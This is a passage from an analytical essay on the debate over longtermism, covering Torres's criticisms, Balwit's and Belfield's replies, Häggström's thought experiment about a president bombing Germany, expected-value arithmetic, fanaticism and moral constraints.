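Torres writes in Current Affairs that critics might suggest longtermism supports "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy". Ansley, an American legal scholar, uses the term for a whole system in which white people overwhelmingly control power and resources and everyday institutions keep it that way, not only for the beliefs of openly racist groups. In this sense, a policy can support white supremacy even if nobody behind it thinks white people are superior. Torres argues that favouring rich countries would entrench a distribution of wealth that colonialism helped to create.

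The essay gives Ansley's name but not her definition, so most readers will have understood the phrase in its ordinary sense. Under Torres's reply, a commenter predicted that the two sides would misunderstand each other, because one would hear a comparison with the Ku Klux Klan while the other meant a system of injustice. Torres says they reached the conclusion by showing the chapter to a scholar of white supremacy, and urges readers to do the same. But Torres does not name the scholar or report the reasoning, so readers have little to assess.

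Beckstead's argument is about innovation and productivity. In the comments on Belfield's reply, one reader applied it to the twelfth century, when it might have favoured saving someone in what is now Turkey over someone in war-torn Britain. Today it favours mostly white countries because they happen to be rich. The argument therefore doesn't assume white superiority, but that does not fully answer a charge of white supremacy in Ansley's sense, which is about who holds wealth and power now.

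Balwit also defends Beckstead by pointing to his charitable work and giving. In 2010 he joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, when it dealt only with global poverty. He founded its first American group, served on its board, and gave thousands of dollars to poverty charities as a graduate student on about $20,000 a year. He did this while writing the thesis, which is good evidence that he did not take the passage as a reason to stop helping poor countries. Torres welcomes the donations but says that the criticism is aimed at an idea, and that someone can accept an argument with racist conclusions without behaving like a racist.

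Balwit argues that the passage is a philosophical exploration with no clear practical consequences, and should no more be judged as everyday advice than a trolley problem should. That defense suits a doctoral thesis better than it suits Bostrom's 2013 paper, which offers a rule for action and appeared in the journal Global Policy. A commenter on Belfield's reply was uneasy even about the thesis, and recalled a 1991 World Bank memo, signed by its chief economist Larry Summers, arguing that moving pollution to poor countries made economic sense. The commenter didn't claim that the memo caused any particular harm, but thought nobody should be surprised when companies act on such reasoning. A parenthesis in the passage about how much cheaper it is to save lives in poor countries would have met most of the commenter's objection.

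It would not have satisfied Torres, who says that a theory with this implication has "gone seriously wrong" whatever happens in practice. If a theory implied that we should kill babies, Torres argues, we could not defend it by saying that circumstances always happened to give us a reason not to. On this view, it is not enough for a theory to support helping people in poor countries because helping them is cheap.

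Torres also says that the ranking follows directly from Beckstead's main argument, but it also needs a factual premise. One commenter suspected that inequality makes societies less stable. If so, widening it could do lasting damage, and the same theory might imply that we should save lives in poor countries first. Ranking people by their usefulness isn't always objectionable either. In an epidemic, many of us would treat nurses first without thinking that a nurse's life is worth more. But the patients who wait can expect to benefit from having more nurses, whereas people in poor countries who went without help so that richer people could innovate might get nothing in return, because much of the benefit would go to people born long after they had died. This is the strongest form of Torres's criticism, and it doesn't depend on the phrase "white supremacy" or on any claim about Beckstead's feelings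 towards the poor.

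## Could longtermism justify neglecting or harming people alive today?

Beckstead was comparing people in rich and poor countries, but anyone whose suffering makes no difference to the far future could lose out in the same way. Torres thinks longtermists have reason to neglect such people and, in an extreme case, to kill them. Balwit answers the charge of neglect mainly by discussing climate change.

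### Climate change

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit separates three questions that she thinks Torres confuses. Do longtermists care about climate change? Will climate change make extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation more likely? Given the answers, should we call it an existential risk?

Balwit says longtermists do care about climate change. Some researchers at longtermist organisations study it, and longtermists have helped raise millions for climate charities. But longtermists disagree about how dangerous it is. Warming might provoke wars between great powers, slow technological progress, make it harder to rebuild after a collapse or set off an extreme feedback. Balwit's example of a feedback is the loss of stratocumulus clouds, which she says could add eight degrees in a year. That speed is doubtful. Her endnote quotes the scientists who modelled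 the effect, who say the clouds broke up faster in the model than they would in nature because the simulated ocean stored too little heat.

Balwit says that longtermists who don't expect a threat to cause extinction or permanent collapse naturally don't call it an existential risk. This doesn't mean they are fine with the harm it would cause, just as someone who calls one event a genocide and another a murder isn't condoning the murder.

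Torres replies that they never said longtermists don't care about climate change, and challenges Balwit to show where they did. In the line she quotes from Aeon, Torres writes that, for longtermists, we "ought not to worry much" about problems that aren't existential risks. That is weaker than the claim Balwit attributes to Torres, but it goes further than saying such problems are a lower priority.

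Torres tentatively agrees that climate change probably won't stop humanity from colonising space in the long run, but objects to the definition of existential risk. On a more reasonable definition, Torres says, climate change would "absolutely" be an existential risk, and a framework that makes existential risk the top priority but excludes all climate change except runaway warming is "deeply flawed". Torres doesn't supply the better definition. A broader one would class both climate change and extinction as existential risks, but people with limited money would still have to choose between them. So Torres and Balwit disagree less about the climate than about how much a disaster should count if humanity can recover from it.

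### Where the next dollar goes

Effective altruists compare causes by importance (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how little money and effort others already devote to it) and tractability (how easy it is to make progress). Balwit thinks existential risks score well on all three. Climate change is important too, but far less neglected. By her figures, it received $5–9 billion a year from philanthropists and hundreds of billions from governments and companies. All longtermist causes together received about $200 million a year, so climate philanthropy alone was 25 to 45 times as large.

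Balwit says longtermists are asking where additional money would do the most good, not how society should divide all its resources. She thinks almost all of them would like society to spend much more on climate change than it does.

The appeal to neglectedness is a good answer for climate change but a poor one for global poverty. When Balwit defends Beckstead, she describes work in low-income countries as comparatively neglected, so neglectedness can't explain why it ranks below existential risk. The ranking must therefore rest on importance, and mostly on counting people who don't exist yet.

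The budgets were also likely to grow. Balwit reports that philanthropists engaged with longtermist ideas had committed about $20 billion, enough for a century at the spending rate she gives. Torres cites $46.1 billion for effective altruism as a whole and concludes that critics have already lost because nobody can compete with that much money.

Much of this was wealth on paper. A large part belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which he had set up to pay for longtermist projects, closed, and its staff, who by then included Beckstead and Balwit, resigned. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, kept operating and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.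 The collapse left longtermists with less money, and made their causes more neglected than Balwit had supposed.

In *Phil Torres' article*, the Forum thread on the Current Affairs essay, one commenter doubted that longtermists face much of a trade-off in practice, since preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters is plausibly a good use of charity even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The commenter expected many longtermists to reject a proposal that was wonderful for future generations but awful for the living. Another participant replied that in that case longtermists either aren't really acting on their theory or haven't noticed the trade-offs. Balwit similarly notes that many longtermists who study biological risks worked on COVID. But this overlap between helping present and future people depends on the projects now available, and Torres is asking what longtermists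 would do without it.

### The president and the lunatic

Torres uses an example from *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book by the mathematical statistician Häggström. The head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. He has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström fears that a president who had taken Bostrom's argument to heart, and could do the calculation, might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. A commenter copied the passage into *Is existential risk a useless category*, a Forum thread about an earlier paper by Torres.

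The passage gives the probability but not the number of future lives. If we use Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴, the expected loss from leaving the lunatic alone is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴, or 100 million lives. Germany has about 83 million people, so the president attacks. The margin is only 17 million, and the result depends heavily on which estimate of the future he uses:

| Lives at stake | Expected loss at one in a million | Chance of success above which the sum favours attack |
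|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁹ (people alive today) | 8,000 | 1 in 96 |
| 2 × 10¹³ (200,000 more years on Earth) | 20 million | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill) | 100 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom, Earth only) | 10 billion | 1 in 120 million |

With Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, almost any probability would be enough.

*More Longtermism* (2022) quotes a parallel case from the journalist Matthew Yglesias. In it, climate change has a 0.001 percent chance of ending humanity, and killing half of everyone would reduce that to 0.0001 percent. Yglesias says that a certain kind of longtermist logic favours the killing. With 10¹⁴ future lives it does not, because the lower risk would save 900 million expected lives but the killing would end about four billion. With 10¹⁶, the lower risk would save 90 billion, so the logic does favour the killing.

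Häggström suggests that the president's calculation might be wrong because destroying Germany would make the world less stable, and might add more than one in a million to the risk of a global nuclear war that ends humanity. Even a smaller increase would be enough, since with 10¹⁴ lives at stake the attack stops being worthwhile if it adds more than about one in six million to the risk of extinction. This is a strong reply, and most real atrocities would probably fail the same test. But the president has to think of it, and Häggström wonders whether we can trust world leaders to understand such points.

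### What Häggström endorsed

Häggström offered the scenario to express his unease about politicians taking Bostrom's reasoning literally as a guide to policy, not to refute longtermism. He wrote that it was hard to find any flaw in the reasoning, and that he was "inclined to accept it as correct" as long as the discussion stayed abstract. By Torres's account, he in the end gave up total utilitarianism for an absolute rule that "there are things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake. Bergström (2016), in a review of Häggström's *Here Be Dragons*, takes the book's main message to be that we need much more research on existential risks.

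In a 2021 comment, preserved in *All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies*, Häggström complained that Torres had made him look like an opponent of longtermism. He wrote that this was far from the first time, that the two had corresponded about it at length in 2020, and that Torres had shown no sympathy. Balwit's post, published some months after the comment, repeats the complaint but also quotes Torres's remark that Häggström "perplexingly" tends to speak well of longtermism. A reader of that remark would not take Häggström for an opponent, so the complaint is weaker where Torres included it.

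In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) writes that longtermism has "a lot going for it", but that he has since come to see it as "an impractical detour" when arguing for action against the risk from AI. He thinks AI might kill everyone alive within a few years, and sees no need to bring in people who will live a million years from now.

### Are the probabilities really tiny?

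Belfield says that longtermists need not rely on minute probabilities. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and Belfield thinks good policies, such as strict arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 percent. This is a sound defence of spending money on arms control, but it makes Häggström's scenario harder to answer. If an atrocity cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation among people alive today, nearly the population of Germany, without counting any future people.

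Belfield also notes that every form of consequentialism faces cases like this, and that other ethical views sometimes do too. A commenter in the thread on Torres's earlier paper agreed, citing torture, civilian deaths in war and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the commenter added that people who defend those acts usually claim to be trading actual lives for other actual lives, whereas the president is trading actual Germans mostly for people who may never exist. A consequentialist who counts future lives in the trillions will also face such cases at much lower probabilities of catastrophe than one who doesn't.

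Refusing to act on tiny probabilities also has drawbacks. *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2020), a blog post, points out that expected utility follows from plausible conditions on consistent preferences, the Savage axioms, and that people who abandon it can end up preferring not to have information. Some of the alternative rules may favour longtermism anyway. However, the axioms don't require utility to rise in proportion to the number of lives. Someone could hold that each extra trillion lives adds less utility than the one before, with a ceiling on the total, and turn down the president's gamble without violating the axioms.

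Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas have shown that this position is uncomfortable too. Someone could swap a certain good for a 99.9 percent chance of something ten times better, then swap that for a slightly smaller chance of something ten times better again, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000, and after 50,000 it is less than 1 in 10²¹. A person who accepts every swap is what decision theorists call a fanatic, someone who lets a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain good. Stopping at some point means turning down a vastly greater prize to avoid a slight drop in probability. The only other way out is to deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

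Häggström doesn't claim to know the answer. He calculates that releasing a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. He takes that number very seriously but won't call the release forbidden on that basis alone. He also notes that if we took Bostrom's largest estimates literally, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths. Crossing a street probably has a higher chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914.

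### How big is the expected future?

The president's calculation also assumes that, if the lunatic fails, humanity will go on to have its 10¹⁴ lives. David Thorstad questions this assumption in a 2023 paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*. If the risk of extinction is one in six in this century and every later one, humanity can expect to survive only (1 − 1/6) ÷ 1/6, or five, more centuries. If eight billion people live 80 years each, a century contains ten billion lives, so the expected future is 50 billion lives. The lunatic's one-in-a-million chance then amounts to an expected loss of about 58,000 lives, including people alive today, and bombing Germany would kill more than a thousand times as many people as it could be expected to save.

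In this model, removing all of this century's risk raises the expected future from five centuries to six. The gain is one century whatever the level of risk, because the later risks remain. So a longtermist can't show that the future has astronomical value just by pointing out how dangerous the present is. To reach 10¹⁴ expected lives at ten billion a century, the risk has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century and stay there. Ord hopes for such a fall and calls the result existential security. A longtermist could reply that we don't need to be confident of it, since even a 1 percent chance of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives gives 10¹⁴ expected lives. This is a fair reply, but the size of the expected future then depends on an unlikely outcome, just as it earlier depended on the lunatic's small chance of success.

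Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, reaches a similar result by considering how long our influence lasts. He grants total utilitarianism and expected value maximisation, and examines attempts to put the world into a better state that then persists. In one of his models, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the other, it settles space, and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. Both models include a small chance each year that some later event will undo the improvement. Halving that chance doubles the value of acting now in a simplified version of the Earth-bound model, but multiplies it by about sixteen in the space model. Even a small credence in a very durable, space-faring future can therefore dominate the expected value. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people willing to base choices on minuscule probabilities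 of astronomical value, but that under some plausible empirical assumptions it depends heavily on those probabilities.

### What would stop the president?

Balwit admits that utopian ideologies have led to some of the worst atrocities in recent history, and that it is an open question whether longtermism is more prone to this than other ideologies. As evidence that it isn't, she first notes that longtermists work to prevent nuclear war and bioweapons attacks, that many give to charity, and that a good number are vegetarian or vegan. In practice, she says, they are "unusually careful not to cause harm".

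The fraud at FTX, less than a year later, counts against this, whatever Bankman-Fried's motives were. Evidence about character also doesn't address Häggström's worry, which was about politicians. Torres shares that worry and quotes Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, warning that longtermism could supply "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve our odds of survival.

Balwit also says that longtermists have written about this danger. She credits Bostrom with being among the first to warn against simply following expected value. She accuses Torres of citing a single paper to show that some longtermists embrace fanaticism, while ignoring several that treat it as a serious problem. This shows that longtermists know about the problem, but a warning helps the president only if it comes with a different way to decide.

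She also places weight on moral uncertainty, because people who doubt their own theory should avoid extreme acts that only one view supports. Whether doubt rules out such acts depends on how they account for it. If the president gives total utilitarianism a 10 percent chance of being right and scales the stakes accordingly, the 100 million lives at risk become 10 million, too few to justify attacking Germany. With 10¹⁶ future lives, the scaled figure is a billion, which by this calculation would justify the attack.

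Surveillance raises the same problem in a milder form. Torres objects that Bostrom has explored global mass surveillance as a protection against individuals who get hold of extremely destructive technology. Belfield replies that existential risks have so far come largely from state militaries and large companies rather than individuals, and he expects this to continue, so watching everybody would bring too little benefit to justify it. That is a good reason to reject the policy now, but it would no longer hold if lone attackers became much more dangerous. Belfield considers a world in which anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon, and there he falls back on his general reply that other ethical views face such dilemmas too.

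A moral constraint on harming people would protect Germany more reliably than any of this. Häggström adopts an absolute one, and Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim about what we ought to do to cases where acting would violate no serious constraint. It is hard to say how firm the constraint should be. If it can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, 10⁵² possible lives will exceed almost any threshold. If it can never be overridden, the president may not kill one innocent person even to ensure humanity's survival, which many people who would never bomb Germany will find hard to accept. Torres is not clearly an absolutist, since they are willing to grant that torturing Joey might be permissible to save a million people from his bomb. Torres's view protects the Germans mainly by not counting people who may never exist against them, so the president has to weigh 8,000 expected deaths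 against 83 million certain ones.
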